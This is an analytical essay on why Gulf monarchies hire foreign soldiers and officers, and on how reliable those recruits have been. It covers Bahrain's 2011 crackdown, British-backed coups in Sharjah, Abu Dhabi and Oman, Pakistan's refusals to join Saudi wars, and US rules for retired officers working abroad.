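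He also finds that Western personnel gave the UAE an advantage over its regional adversaries, though the country never organised itself to use that advantage. Western personnel brought it only parity with the other Western-aligned Gulf states, because those states hire from the same labour market.

The most striking appointment was that of Mike Hindmarsh, who had commanded Australia's Special Air Service Regiment and later its special operations forces. After retiring from the Australian Army in 2009, he became an adviser to Abu Dhabi's crown prince. He commanded the UAE's Presidential Guard from 2011 to 2024, according to the Wikipedia biography *Mike Hindmarsh*, and now heads Zayed Military University. The Australian Department of Defence's *Foreign Military Service*, a briefing for the Senate, confirms that he held the command.

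The Presidential Guard includes conventional and special forces. According to the Wikipedia article *United Arab Emirates Presidential Guard*, it absorbed the Emiri Guard, a professional force that grew out of the armed retainers who protected the ruler. Those retainers came from tribes with a long record of loyalty to him. An Australian general would have struggled to lead such men against the ruling family.

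In Bahrain, members of the ruling family instead command many foreign soldiers. In both countries, the commander and his men have little in common beyond their employer, which makes it harder for them to conspire. The crown prince may just have wanted the best special forces officer he could hire, but the arrangement would have been safer for him than giving the command to an ambitious Emirati with tribal support.

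Hindmarsh's position was unusual. Middle East Eye's *Outsourcing war* describes a Western commander who held Emirati military rank but called himself a "civilian contractor". One Gulf specialist presumed that such commanders had influenced planning alongside senior Emiratis. Other Western officers in Emirati uniform appeared to work only in training. An Emirati company, Knowledge Point, employs many former American officers to train and advise the forces, and some of that work is routine, such as writing textbooks.

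### Why conscription didn't replace contract soldiers

Conscription could in principle have given Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE enough citizens to stop hiring abroad, but Barany says the governments mainly wanted to teach young men discipline, prepare them for work and make them more patriotic. The Strategy Bridge's *Little Sparta's Big Ambitions* says the UAE wanted both national cohesion and manpower. It adds that some commentators see conscription as a way to reduce Islamist influence among citizens of the poorer northern emirates.

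Military Periscope disagrees about Qatar, where it says the large number of foreigners in the enlisted ranks forced the government to introduce conscription. Events after 2017 give this view some support, because they suggest the government was not only trying to teach discipline. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were threatening Qatar, which began buying large amounts of advanced weaponry without enough people to operate it. A 2018 law extended service from a few months to a year for men aged 18 to 35, according to Unipath's *Qatar Expands Military Recruitment* (2019).

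Whatever rulers' motives for hiring foreigners, the UAE has too few young citizens to fill its forces. If half of its 1.2 million citizens are male and 2 percent of those turn 18 each year, conscription would bring in at most 12,000 men a year. If each served for a year, they would make up about 19 percent of a force of 63,000, and many would still be in training. The army would have to start again with a new group every year, whereas a contract soldier can stay for a decade and become good at his job.

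Citizens are also harder to send into danger. The UAE sent some conscripts to Yemen despite their lack of combat experience. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it stopped sending them after an attack by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement it was fighting, killed 45 Emiratis on 4 September 2015. Most of the war dead whom the Gulf militaries publicly mourned were Emiratis, so citizens did some of the fighting, but the government was less willing to risk conscripts than professionals.

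Barany lists Kuwait's conscription among the reasons why many foreign soldiers' contracts were not renewed. Al Defaiya's *Kuwait Armed Forces Announce Amendments to National Military Service Law* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government exempted every man who is an only son or was born before 1 January 2012. The oldest men still covered will turn 18 in 2030, so conscription will give Kuwait no new soldiers until then.

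Gulf governments can also recruit female citizens. According to Ben Ari (2026), in *Gulf states want women in uniform*, they are opening more military roles to women, from officers to pilots, as regional threats grow. Restrictions remain, and in some cases a woman may need her husband's approval.

### What analysts expect after the 2026 war

*Gulf Security Strategies After the Iran War* (Samaan, 2026) counts 1,372 missile and 4,415 drone attacks by Iran on the Gulf states in about six weeks of 2026. Air defence against such attacks depends more on radar operators and maintenance crews than on large numbers of infantry.

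Gulf governments soon looked abroad for such people. *Gulf states turn to private foreign military specialists amid Iran attacks* (Kemal, 2026) reports that they asked private military companies, through intermediaries, for radar operators, ground crews, electronic warfare specialists and pilots. They wanted people who already knew the systems, because training new people would take too long. Kemal's sources are anonymous and work in or near an industry that profits from this demand, so they may have exaggerated it, but the kinds of specialists they list are plausible given how Iran attacked.

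One source said that many retired American and British advisers had proved ineffective, and that the Gulf states were now looking to Pakistan, Egypt and other Muslim-majority countries. They would hire Europeans mostly as engineers and systems specialists. If this happens, the governments will be no less dependent on foreigners. They will only have changed which ones they hire, much as they did when they replaced Arab workers with Asians.

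RANE, a risk-analysis firm, expects the Gulf states to keep small, specialised militaries and rely on foreign forces to support them (*The Demographic Drag on Gulf States' Military Strength*, 2026). It saw little sign that the war had made citizens more nationalistic or more willing to accept casualties. It warns that this reliance leaves the Gulf states exposed to interruptions in military supplies and to their protectors' own strategies.

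Samaan also expects limited personnel to remain a constraint and the Gulf states to keep relying on American assistance, particularly for air defence. But he thinks they have more to learn from South Korea, Ukraine, Singapore and Israel than from the United States. All four conscript their citizens, and Gulf governments would have to ask much more of their own citizens to copy them fully.

### The citizens in command

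Gulf rulers carefully choose the citizens at the top of their forces. Members of the ruling family typically head the armed services, and Barany found that tribal background affects an officer's career from selection as a cadet to senior command. In the UAE, the most sensitive posts tend to go to men with *asil*, roughly "authenticity", which *Razones de la efectividad de las Fuerzas Armadas de EAU*, a University of Navarra review of an earlier book by Yates, explains as descent from the older Arabian tribes. In Bahrain, every member of the Supreme Defence Council belongs to the royal family, according to ADHRB.

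Graduates of Gulf military academies can expect to reach full colonel unless they are egregiously incompetent or undisciplined, according to CSIS's *Military Officers in the Gulf*, another study by Barany. Princes who want to be pilots usually get to fly. The Bahraini and Saudi forces exclude almost all Shia, though Kuwait's do not. Rulers accept weaker officers in return for the support of the officers' families and tribes.

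Citizens can also be hard to dismiss. An Emirati colonel told Barany that he had wanted to fire or retire several incompetent sergeants. The sergeants contacted their tribal leader, who went to senior politicians, and the politicians told the colonel to find another solution. The Pakistanis whom Bahrain deported in 2013 had no tribal leader who could intervene for them in this way.

Rulers put up with this because the ties that protect a bad sergeant also bring them recruits and political support. Tribal leaders encourage young men to enlist, and in Oman these leaders receive an annual stipend for their loyalty and for mobilising their tribes behind the state. To broaden his base in the 1980s, Sultan Qaboos recruited from previously disadvantaged tribes, and he could rely on them during unrest in 1994 and 2004–05.

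No Gulf ruler has tried to govern with foreign forces alone. Even Bahrain's rulers, who distrust most of their citizens, keep relatives and allied tribes in command, and the UAE put Hindmarsh in charge of a guard with roots in loyal tribes. The Gulf record can therefore show how useful foreigners are to a ruler who has a trusted domestic core, but not whether he could survive without that core.

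## Do foreign recruits obey when ordered against citizens?

A ruler who hires foreigners to protect him from his own people learns whether they will obey only when they face a crowd. The best-documented test in the Gulf is Bahrain's 2011 uprising, when security forces that included many foreigners confronted mass protests by citizens.

### The uprising and the crackdown

Protests began in Bahrain on 14 February 2011. The demonstrators, mainly from the country's Shia majority, wanted political reform, and many gathered at the Pearl Roundabout in Manama, the capital. On 17 February soldiers and police attacked peaceful protesters there, according to the US State Department's *Human Rights Report* for 2011. The soldiers and police followed their orders, but this didn't help the king. An official inquiry concluded, in a chapter that Jadaliyya reprinted, that police killings of civilians brought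 more people into the streets.

The standoff lasted another month. On 14 March, Saudi Arabia and the UAE sent 1,000 soldiers and dozens of military vehicles to support the monarchy, according to PBS's *Independent commission: Bahrain tortured activists in deadly crackdown*. Within days Bahraini forces drove the protesters out of the roundabout, cleared it with bulldozers and tore down the monument in the middle. *Events of 2011*, a review of that year's human rights abuses, describes how they then arrested thousands of demonstrators and sympathisers. A state of emergency lasted until 1 June.

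In July King Hamad ordered an inquiry under Cherif Bassiouni, an Egyptian-American law professor who had led human rights investigations for the United Nations. Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues' *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (2011) counted 35 deaths between 14 February and 15 April. The dead included protesters, expatriate workers, police officers and soldiers. Five people died under torture. Nigel Rodley, one of the commissioners, spoke of a "systematic practice of torture", according to The National's *Bahrain welcomes findings of abuse report*.

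If the torture was systematic, a few undisciplined recruits can't explain it. A week before the report appeared, Hokayem (2011) warned in *Security Sectors in the Gulf* that blaming rogue elements and recommending better training would ignore the deliberate use of force. On this view, the men who beat prisoners were doing roughly what their superiors wanted.

### Who faced the protesters?

Barany writes that Bahrain's government deployed mainly Pakistani personnel against the protesters. He puts the number of Pakistanis in the country's security services at 10,000. Hokayem writes that the government used every branch of its forces and that all of them remained cohesive. Both accounts can be right if Pakistani police did most of the street policing and Bahraini units supported them.

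Bassiouni and colleagues examined the use of force by the Interior Ministry, the Bahrain Defence Force, the National Security Agency and the National Guard. They organized these findings by institution rather than by nationality, so it is hard to compare a Pakistani policeman with a Bahraini soldier who received the same order. Many Bahrainis blamed foreigners for the worst abuses, but Hokayem points out that this may only reflect how many foreigners there were and how often commanders deployed them.

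Language may also have made a difference. Barany notes that most Pakistanis in these forces speak only the most basic Arabic. A policeman who can't talk to a crowd has fewer ways to disperse it without violence, and he is less likely to understand an argument for changing sides.

### The recruitment drive in Pakistan

Bahrain was looking for more foreigners soon after the first protests. Davidson cites reports that a Pakistani conglomerate with close links to Pakistan's military was recruiting thousands of soldiers and flying them to Bahrain. Pakistani newspapers carried advertisements for men urgently needed in the Bahraini National Guard. Later in 2011 there were reports of recruiting in Indonesia and Malaysia too.

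*Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* (Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl, 2025) instead dates the drive to after the uprising and treats it as preparation for future protests. It cites a later book by Barany on a campaign in Pakistan to recruit up to 2,500 riot police, drill instructors and security guards. There may have been one long campaign or several.

Whichever date is right, the new recruits can't explain much of what happened in March. Only four weeks passed between the first protest and the arrival of Saudi and Emirati troops, which left little time to hire, transport and train anyone. The foreigners who faced the protesters were mostly men Bahrain already employed. Recruiters had visited Makran, a coastal region that includes part of Pakistan's Balochistan province, in 2009, according to the Islamic Human Rights Commission, an advocacy group. But Lutfi's *The Baloch Network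 behind Bahrain's Regime Stability* traces the ruling family's use of Baloch soldiers and police back nearly a century, to when Britain protected Bahrain.

The recruitment drive does show that the rulers thought recruits of this kind had been effective, since they wanted more of them just after watching their forces face an uprising.

### Attacks on South Asian residents

The commission also found, according to Human Rights Watch, that demonstrators had attacked expatriates, "especially South Asian workers". The attacks increased on 13 March, the day before Saudi and Emirati troops arrived. Attackers beat one Pakistani man to death, injured another who later died, and attacked homes where Pakistanis lived, according to The Express Tribune's *Bahrain commission report* (2011).

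The commission took these details from Bahrain's Interior Ministry and Pakistan's foreign ministry. The Interior Ministry ran the police who were fighting the protesters, so it had an interest in making the protesters look violent. But the US State Department also reported that rioters killed at least two South Asian residents that year. Global Issues' *Foreign Labourers Targeted Throughout Bahrain* (2011) gave an early count of four Pakistanis dead and around 40 injured, which later reports don't support.

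Many Pakistanis in Bahrain worked as riot and security police, and revenge for the crackdown is a likely motive for attacks on other Pakistanis. But Indians, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were attacked too. The prime minister met diplomats from all four countries and assured them that Bahrain needed expatriates and would protect them. By using foreigners as riot police, the government had endangered other foreigners, including people whose work it needed.

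The attacks may also have made the foreign police more reliable, because a Pakistani officer who had seen protesters beat other Pakistanis had reason to fear the protesters winning, whatever he thought of his employer.

### Why did the forces hold?

Foreign recruits obeyed in Bahrain, but so did Bahraini soldiers, and Bahraini officers gave orders. The monarchy also had support among Sunni citizens, and protesters attacked some of them for their loyalty.

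Bahrain's forces may have obeyed because almost none of their members, Bahraini or Pakistani, belonged to the Shia community that was protesting. ADHRB's *Sectarianization of Security Forces* (2017) describes how the security services largely refuse to hire Shia and instead recruit Sunnis at home and abroad. A force of only Sunni citizens might have obeyed just as well, if Bahrain could have found enough of them.

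Bahrainis in other state jobs did take sides, or at least the government believed they did. The commission investigated allegations that staff at the Salmaniya Medical Complex, a hospital in Manama, had joined unauthorised marches. Public bodies fired hundreds of employees suspected of supporting the protests. A police force with many Shia members might have split similarly. But the uprising might also have been smaller, since Shia unemployment was high and exclusion from security jobs was one of the community's grievances.

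The Saudi and Emirati troops also make the case harder to interpret. Bahrain's security forces had already used lethal force on 17 February, almost a month before those troops arrived, so they didn't need foreign backing to obey. But the February attack failed to end the protests, while the March operation succeeded with allied troops in the country. Those troops may have freed Bahraini units for the streets, or convinced everyone that the monarchy would survive, which would have given the police little reason to desert.

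Oman's forces, which consist almost entirely of citizens, also obeyed orders to use violence against fellow citizens. In March 2011 police and later the army violently removed protesters in the city of Sohar. Oman's protests threatened the ruler much less than Bahrain's did.

In Libya, by contrast, Muammar Gaddafi's foreign recruits would have been too few to save him even if they had all stayed loyal. He had recruited foreigners since the 1970s and reportedly used many of them against the rebels in 2011, but parts of his army defected, NATO bombed the rest, and he lost the war.

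### From recruit to citizen

Bahrain's government has also given many Sunni foreigners citizenship. Before this accelerated in the 2000s, perhaps 70 to 75 percent of citizens were Shia. Davidson wrote in 2014 that officials now often claimed Sunnis and Shia were about equal in number.

Nobody outside the government knows how many people it has naturalised. Official figures published in 2008 showed the total population growing by more than 40 percent between 2002 and 2007. Analysts calculated that natural growth would have added only 47,000 citizens in those years, and concluded that the state had probably naturalised more than 72,000 people. In 2010 opposition groups estimated that 65,000 to 100,000 Sunnis had joined the voter rolls over the previous decade. The two estimates are not directly comparable because the second counts only voters and covers a longer period. The opposition also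 had a reason to prefer a high number.

Most of these people can't have been serving police or soldiers, because Bahrain's security services had only about 21,000 members in total in 2006. Many were probably relatives of recruits, and others may have had no connection to the forces.

Even the opposition's highest estimate doesn't support the claim that Sunni and Shia citizens were equal in number. Bahrain had roughly 600,000 citizens around 2010. If 100,000 of them were newly naturalised Sunnis and Shia made up 70 percent of the other 500,000, Shia would still have been about 58 percent of all citizens. The new voters' children would lower that figure somewhat. Either the government naturalised far more people than its critics thought, or officials were exaggerating the change.

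In 2006 Salah al-Bandar, a British citizen of Sudanese origin who worked for Bahrain's Ministry for Cabinet Affairs, published a report on what he said was a secret plan by a group inside the government to deprive the Shia of their rights. According to Davidson, the report also implied an effort to make the Shia a minority within a few years and to change electoral districts in ways that would reduce the influence of Shia members of parliament. The government deported al-Bandar and banned the state-backed media from covering the story. Its reaction made many Bahrainis more suspicious, though it doesn't prove his claims, and protesters demanded an investigation.

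Al-Bandar was himself a foreign employee, and the state easily deported him, but only after he had published what he knew. The risk of deportation had not kept him quiet while he had access to the government's papers.

Naturalisation made the foreign police a bigger grievance for the opposition. Activists complained that the men confronting them often weren't Bahraini and sometimes weren't even Arab. Some of those men were also becoming citizens, with homes in new villages away from the older Shia ones and votes that counted against the Shia. A ruler who hires outsiders to contain unrest can give people another reason to protest.

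Naturalisation also changes the recruits. Foreigners are attractive as guards partly because they don't care who governs the country, but a naturalised policeman has a house, a vote and children who will grow up as Bahrainis. He has good reason to defend a monarchy that favours Sunnis, but he also has interests of his own and may expect the state to find his sons jobs. If Bahrain tried to reconcile with its Shia citizens by opening the police to them, these families would have a lot to lose.

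Bahrain keeps much more control over recruits who remain foreigners, such as the 180 Pakistani soldiers it deported in 2013. Barany doesn't report what they had done, so the case isn't evidence of a refusal to act against citizens. It does show that problems with discipline continued after the uprising, and that Bahrain could still send foreign soldiers home in large groups.

### The battalion in Abu Dhabi

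Erik Prince, Blackwater's founder, built a secret force of 800 Colombians and South Africans for Abu Dhabi's crown prince, as part of the UAE's planning for an uprising that never came. His company, Reflex Responses, received a $529 million contract to strengthen the Emirati military. According to Davidson, the recruits entered the country posing as construction workers and were based in the interior of Abu Dhabi.

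The contract comes to about $660,000 per man, though it presumably also paid for equipment, training and the base. The force's planned tasks included handling internal revolts, carrying out special operations at home and abroad, and protecting oil pipelines and skyscrapers from terrorists. One document described controlling a crowd that had clubs and stones but no firearms.

There is good evidence that the UAE hired these men and planned to use them against unrest, but much less about what they did afterwards. The UAE had no mass street protests in 2011, and it dealt with its critics by arresting and trying them. Davidson reports that in 2013 the South Africans were understood to be training for operations against pirates while the Colombians focused on internal security. That assignment doesn't show that the Colombians ever faced a crowd. Colombians have also fought for the UAE in Yemen,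 but that isn't evidence of how they would treat Emiratis.

The crowd in the plans may not have been citizens. Hokayem thought the force could be intended for use against foreign workers as well as domestic opponents. Almost nine in ten residents in the UAE are noncitizens, so a riot in a labour camp might be more likely than an Emirati uprising.

Bahrain's foreign recruits were mostly Sunni Muslims, and they used force against a mainly Shia crowd. Differences of sect, language and nationality apparently outweighed their shared religion. This fits poorly with Prince's reported instruction to hire no Muslims, on the theory that they wouldn't kill other Muslims. The instruction also wasn't typical of the region, since Barany finds that the vast majority of contract soldiers in the Gulf are Sunni Muslims.

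Davidson also cites reports that the head of Saudi Arabia's National Security Council made two quiet trips to Pakistan in 2011 to ask for support in case protests broke out at home. In Kuwait, the opposition politician Musallam al-Barrak said he feared that the government was hiring Jordanians, but Davidson found no evidence of this.

### Why states recruit legionnaires

The political scientist Elizabeth Grasmeder has compiled the largest collection of data on foreign soldiers. She calls them legionnaires, meaning members of a state's armed forces who are not its citizens or subjects. Her definition excludes private contractors, so it might not cover a company's battalion like the one in Abu Dhabi. In *Brothers in Arms* (2020), she identified 172 recruitment programmes since 1815 and found that 31 states were recruiting foreigners in early 2020. She later expanded the data to 231 policies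 in 91 states.

Grasmeder argues in *Leaning on Legionnaires* (2021) that states recruit foreigners when they face a severe threat to their territory, political limits on recruiting citizens, or both. She explains that governments may worry that citizen recruits will attack from inside the army or later use their training against the regime (quoted in The World's *When putsch comes to shove, part II*, 2022). Her *Moscow's Search for Foreign Recruits Reveals Its Growing Desperation* (2023) lists the conditions that make leaders doubt their citizens, including past coups, insurgencies and political divisions between ethnic groups.

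Bahrain fits this description well. But Grasmeder explains why governments hire foreigners, and a government can be wrong about how its recruits will behave. The four detailed cases in her dissertation are Angola, Germany, India and the United States, so they offer little direct evidence about the Gulf.

### Coups, uprisings and mutinies

Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *The dictator's legionnaires*, used Grasmeder's data to test whether foreign recruits make autocrats safer. They compared the yearly probability of a coup attempt or a new mass uprising in autocracies with and without legionnaires from 1946 to 2010, adjusting for factors such as wealth, population, military size and how far one person dominated the government. A country counted as having legionnaires if it had an open recruitment policy that lasted at least six months, brought in at least 100 people and wasn't limited to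 foreigners of the same ethnicity.

| Event | How often it occurred per country-year | Difference associated with legionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt | 6.2% | 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Start of a mass uprising | 3.6% | about 2.7 points lower with controls; 1.5 points lower without them, which is not statistically significant |

If a ruler's yearly risk of a coup attempt fell from 6.2 to 2.5 percent, his chance of facing at least one within ten years would fall from about 47 to about 22 percent, assuming each year's risk is independent.

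Mehrl and Escribà-Folch argue that foreigners deter uprisings because people expect them to shoot. In additional tests, they found that autocracies with legionnaires repressed ongoing uprisings more harshly, and that coup attempts there were less likely to succeed. In Idi Amin's Uganda, for example, rebellious officers captured Kampala, the capital, in 1974, but units under commanders from Sudan and Zaire refused to join them and helped defeat the coup.

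But the foreigners may not have caused the difference. Countries rarely start or stop recruiting foreigners, so the researchers mostly compared countries that recruit them with countries that don't, rather than each country before and after a change. The two groups may differ in ways the controls miss. For example, a Gulf monarchy with a powerful foreign protector might have few coups regardless of who served in its army. The estimate for uprisings also depends heavily on the choice of controls, since it roughly doubles when the model includes military spending.

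The data could also understate foreigners' effectiveness, because rulers who expect trouble may be the most eager to hire them. The data don't distinguish an army with 100 foreigners from one that is mostly foreign, and they end just before Bahrain's uprising.

Recruiting foreigners can lead the citizens who serve with them to mutiny. Escribà-Folch and colleagues studied mutinies worldwide from 1948 to 2015, defining them as revolts by soldiers over their conditions, without an attempt to take power. In the year a state began recruiting foreigners, the probability of a mutiny was 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points higher. Mutinies occurred in only about 3.4 percent of the observations, so the risk roughly doubled, probably because local soldiers feared for their pay and promotions. The estimate is based on just 43 cases of a state starting to recruit foreigners, and a few more could change it.

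Once in place, foreign legionnaires seemed to limit the added risk of mutiny during civil conflicts. Civil conflict was associated with a 2.8-point higher risk of mutiny in states without legionnaires, but only a 0.5-point higher risk in states with them, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Commanders may have given the foreigners the jobs that local soldiers most resented.

The result for protests is much less clear. Protests were associated with a 2.5-point higher risk of mutiny whether or not a state had legionnaires, but the estimate was statistically significant only for states without them. Few cases involved both foreign recruits and mass protests.

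None of these studies isolates the effect of being foreign on a soldier's willingness to obey. To do that, researchers would need to know which units received orders to use force, who served in them and whether they obeyed. Gulf governments don't even publish how many of their soldiers are foreign.

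## Do foreign personnel answer to other governments and employers?

The foreign police who faced the crowds in Bahrain took their orders from the king's commanders. But many foreigners in Gulf service also have a government at home that can recall them, prosecute them or stop their pensions. This usually makes little difference, because the home government wants the ruler to stay in power, but Britain decided three times between 1965 and 1970 that it wanted a different ruler.

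### Three rulers removed with British help

Until 1971 Britain protected the Trucial States, the small sheikhdoms that later formed the UAE. In *Persian Gulf coups misrepresented*, Bradshaw and Curtis (2022) describe an unwritten British policy of overthrowing Gulf rulers who broke their treaty commitments, failed to develop their states or refused advice. They write that the Foreign Office orchestrated coups in Sharjah in 1965, Abu Dhabi in 1966 and Oman in 1970.

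Sheikh Saqr of Sharjah admired Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and welcomed a mission from the Arab League, which British officials feared would bring Egyptian influence into the Gulf. In June 1965 he was lured to a meeting in Dubai, where the Trucial Oman Scouts, a local force under British command, disarmed his bodyguards and escorted him to the airport. His family, which had supported his removal, made his cousin Khalid ruler. Saqr accused the British of deposing him. The Arabian Gulf Digital Archive has their responses in a Foreign Office file, *Internal political situation* (1965). BBC News' *Secret deals ending Britain's control in Gulf revealed* calls the episode a British-sponsored coup and cites eyewitnesses.

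In Abu Dhabi the ruling family was frustrated that Sheikh Shakhbut had done so little with the country's new oil income. In August 1966 a British official, Glen Balfour-Paul, told him that the family wanted his brother Zayed to replace him and that Britain agreed. According to Historydraft's *Zayed bin Sultan Al Nahyan*, a brief online account, the Scouts then provided safe transport for Shakhbut's departure. Because the Scouts were British-led, he almost certainly understood that British force backed his removal. British officers also commanded the defence force he had begun building the year before.

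These two cases are weaker evidence of disloyalty among employees than they first seem, because the Scouts never worked for Saqr or Shakhbut. Britain paid them and gave them their orders, and they did what Britain wanted. If the two sheikhs had any choice, their mistake was to have no comparable force of their own.

Britain helped the Sultan of Oman, Said bin Taimur, defeat a rebellion in the 1950s, and in return for more aid he accepted British officers on attachment to his army. They held almost every command above platoon level, according to Military Strategy Magazine, and a serving British colonel commanded the whole force. By 1970 Said was losing a war against Marxist rebels in the southern province of Dhofar. British officials concluded that he had to be removed and contacted his son Qaboos, whom Said was keeping under house arrest.

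On 23 July 1970 British officers used Sultan Said's own army to depose him. The commander, John Graham, called together the senior Arab officers of the Desert Regiment and told them about a letter in which Qaboos "commanded" the British officers to act. The British had already persuaded the sheikh who led 500 guards outside the palace to tell his men to stand aside. Most of the soldiers who went in were Arabs, which helped hide how far Britain was involved. Chalke History Festival's *Coup D'état Oman*, a summary of a talk by Ray Kane, whose company had orders to capture Said, acknowledges that he and others had betrayed a pledge of loyalty to the ruler.

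During the attack, Said told an adviser to send an urgent message to Hugh Oldman, the senior British officer in Muscat. Oldman ignored it because he had helped plan the coup. Said signed an abdication, and a Royal Air Force plane flew him out. For about forty years the British government maintained that its officers had acted on their own initiative.

The worked example of the loyal foreign officer left out his home government, which can change three of the numbers if it wants a coup. Suppose its officers run the army, raising the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9. It can also fly its people out if the plan fails, which cuts his loss from 200 to 50. (Britain had a similar plan for Qaboos.) Refusing to take part might end his career at home, so suppose loyalty is now worth 30 instead of 100. If success would still bring him 50, betrayal is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40, and he betrays the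 ruler without being offered anything extra.

Said could have expelled any British officer he distrusted, but he could not do without Britain as a supplier. British officers commanded nearly all his units, and he needed British help to fight the war, so expelling them all would have come close to disarming himself. Qaboos kept British officers for years after taking the throne, while the war continued.

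### Recruits from a province in revolt

A foreign soldier can also have loyalties at home other than to his government. Men from Dhofar served in the forces of the Trucial States, and then of the UAE, from the late 1950s to 1973. For most of that time, their home province was in revolt against the Sultan of Oman. Yates and Rossiter's *Mitigating the Risks of Imported Soldiery* (2023) examines how Britain tried to manage the danger.

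British intelligence knew that some members of the British-led Scouts had operated with the rebel Dhofar Liberation Front while on leave. The Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Intelligence reports* (1969) lists reports about them from late 1968 and 1969.

A confidential paper in the archive's *Future of Trucial Oman Scouts in United Arab Emirates* (1969) argued against dismissing the Dhofaris. It cited an unconfirmed report that the Ma'ashani, a tribe from which many of the Scouts came, were turning against the Sultan. If the report was true, releasing the men would probably strengthen the rebels. The paper proposed keeping them until the end of 1971 if possible, then placing some in local police forces and paying the rest a gratuity. Britain, which was about to withdraw from the Gulf, also needed experienced soldiers in the meantime.

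The Scouts had already stopped recruiting Dhofaris, and the number of Dhofaris in the force had fallen from 193 to 179 in two months. The loss of 14 men hardly mattered to the Scouts but could matter more in Dhofar. According to the British Modern Military History Society's *The Dhofar War*, many rebels there were disaffected former members of the Scouts or the Sultan's army and knew how government forces moved.

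Yates and Rossiter conclude that British intelligence never penetrated the Dhofaris' linguistic and social world, and that its threat analysis did not properly account for the war in Dhofar. Barany argues that foreigners are safer because they have few ties to the local population. The Dhofaris did have few ties to Sharjah or Abu Dhabi, but it was hard to tell which of them were dangerous because their officers had equally few ties to them. However, the Dhofaris never overthrew a ruler in the Trucial States, so the fears about them may have been exaggerated.

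### Foreign fighters in ruling-family disputes

Foreign soldiers can't easily claim a Gulf throne themselves, but they can help a rival claim it. In June 1987 Sheikh Abd al-Aziz, a brother of the ruler of Sharjah, seized the ruler's court and declared himself the rightful ruler. He held the court for four days with a few hundred mercenaries from the emiri guard, according to MERIP, a magazine about the Middle East. The other rulers in the UAE then brokered a compromise that restored his brother and made Abd al-Aziz crown prince, a post he lost in 1990.

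The guards hired to protect the ruler's court occupied it for his brother, Abd al-Aziz. Perhaps they preferred him, or perhaps they followed the member of the family who was giving them orders. A foreign guard has little way of knowing which prince will win, and he could lose his job if he backs the wrong one.

Sheikh Hamad deposed his father, Khalifa, as emir of Qatar in June 1995, and in February 1996 Hamad's government said it had foiled a plot to restore Khalifa. The evidence that foreign mercenaries were involved comes largely from Paul Barril, a former French gendarmerie officer. In a 2018 Al Jazeera documentary, he said he had prepared an armed operation for Khalifa with foreign fighters and support from neighbouring governments.

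Barril's account needs caution because he was describing his own exploits more than twenty years later. Al Jazeera, which receives money from the Qatari state, also broadcast the film while Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain were blockading Qatar, when the government had a strong reason to publicise their alleged role. The plot collapsed before any fighters Barril had assembled could restore the deposed ruler, so the case shows that such a ruler could look for mercenaries but doesn't show whether they could have won.

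Qatar's courts also convicted many people who were not hired outsiders, including members of the security forces and a cousin of the emir who had once been police chief. The government later withdrew citizenship from thousands of members of one clan of the Al Murra, a tribe that lives on both sides of the Saudi border. It associated some of these people with the plot. The events of 1996 would have given a worried ruler at least as much reason to watch his relatives and citizens as his foreign staff.

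### When Pakistan says no

Of all foreign personnel, serving troops are the most under their home government's control. In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began bombing the Houthis in Yemen, and Saudi Arabia asked Pakistan for aircraft, warships and soldiers. Saudi Arabia had good reason to expect them, because Pakistan had sent troops to the kingdom before and had received $1.5 billion from it the previous year. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had also spent years in exile there.

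Pakistan's parliament debated the request for several days and on 10 April voted unanimously for neutrality. It promised to support Saudi Arabia if anyone threatened the kingdom's territory or the holy cities of Mecca and Medina, but refused to join a war in Yemen. The UAE's minister of state for foreign affairs, Anwar Gargash, warned that Pakistan would face serious consequences for its ambiguous position.

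Saudi Arabia found soldiers elsewhere, with Sudan sending thousands of men to the war. In 2018 Pakistan sent more troops to Saudi Arabia, officially to train and advise inside the country. So a rich government can replace some of the help that one supplier refuses, but it has to accept the next supplier's conditions.

The 2015 vote also didn't call home the Pakistanis whom Gulf forces had hired as individuals. Governments have less direct control over such men, but still have some. Pakistan's generals, for example, had close links to the conglomerate that was recruiting for Bahrain in 2011, and could have made the recruitment drive much harder if they had opposed it. In 2017, Pakistan also formally permitted Raheel Sharif, its retired army chief, to lead a Saudi-based military coalition.

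On 17 September 2025 Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a mutual defence agreement under which an attack on either country counts as an attack on both. Each government still has to decide what kind of help a particular attack requires, so the agreement may not spare the Saudis from having to ask for help case by case, as they did in 2015.

The test came in 2026, when Iran struck Saudi Arabia during its war with the United States and Israel. Pakistan, which shares a long border with Iran and has a large Shia minority, did not join the fighting against Iran. It mediated instead, helping to arrange the April ceasefire and hosting talks between American and Iranian officials. A few days after the ceasefire, Saudi Arabia announced that Pakistani fighter aircraft had arrived at one of its bases.

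Pakistan's mediation may have been worth more to the Saudis than a few squadrons, since it helped stop the missiles. But Pakistan decided how and when to help based on its own interests, much as it had in 2015.

### American rules for retired officers

The United States also claims authority over people who have left its forces. The Constitution bars federal office-holders from accepting jobs or pay from a foreign state without the consent of Congress. The US government applies this rule to military retirees who draw a pension, because it can recall them to duty. Congress has consented in advance, provided the retiree gets approval from both his service and the State Department.

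A retired US colonel who wants to advise the Emirati army must file a request that describes the job and the pay. His service checks for conflicts and security risks, and then the State Department considers whether the job would harm US foreign relations. If he starts work without approval, the government can withhold his pension. The rule has no criminal penalty of its own, and it doesn't apply to someone who left the military without retiring.

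The Washington Post, which sued to obtain the records, reported in 2022 that officials had approved about 95 percent of more than 500 requests since 2015. QOSHE's *Why the Gulf States Stay Loyal to the US* (2025), a reprinted article, cites the Post's investigation as showing that up to 280 American veterans have contractor jobs in the UAE and up to 500 in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi figure looks like a mistake, since the Post gave roughly that total for retirees working for all foreign governments.

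Foreign personnel have held some important posts. According to QOSHE, Stephen Toumajan, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, commanded a special operations helicopter unit in the UAE and later the Joint Aviation Command, which runs most of the country's combat helicopters. If Washington had wanted him to leave, it could have pressured him through his pension, but his Emirati salary might easily have been worth more.

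Export law gives the US government a stronger tool. Americans generally need a licence to provide a "defence service" to a foreign government, which can include training or technical help as well as weapons. Breaking the rules can be a crime, and the law also applies to Americans living abroad, including in Abu Dhabi.

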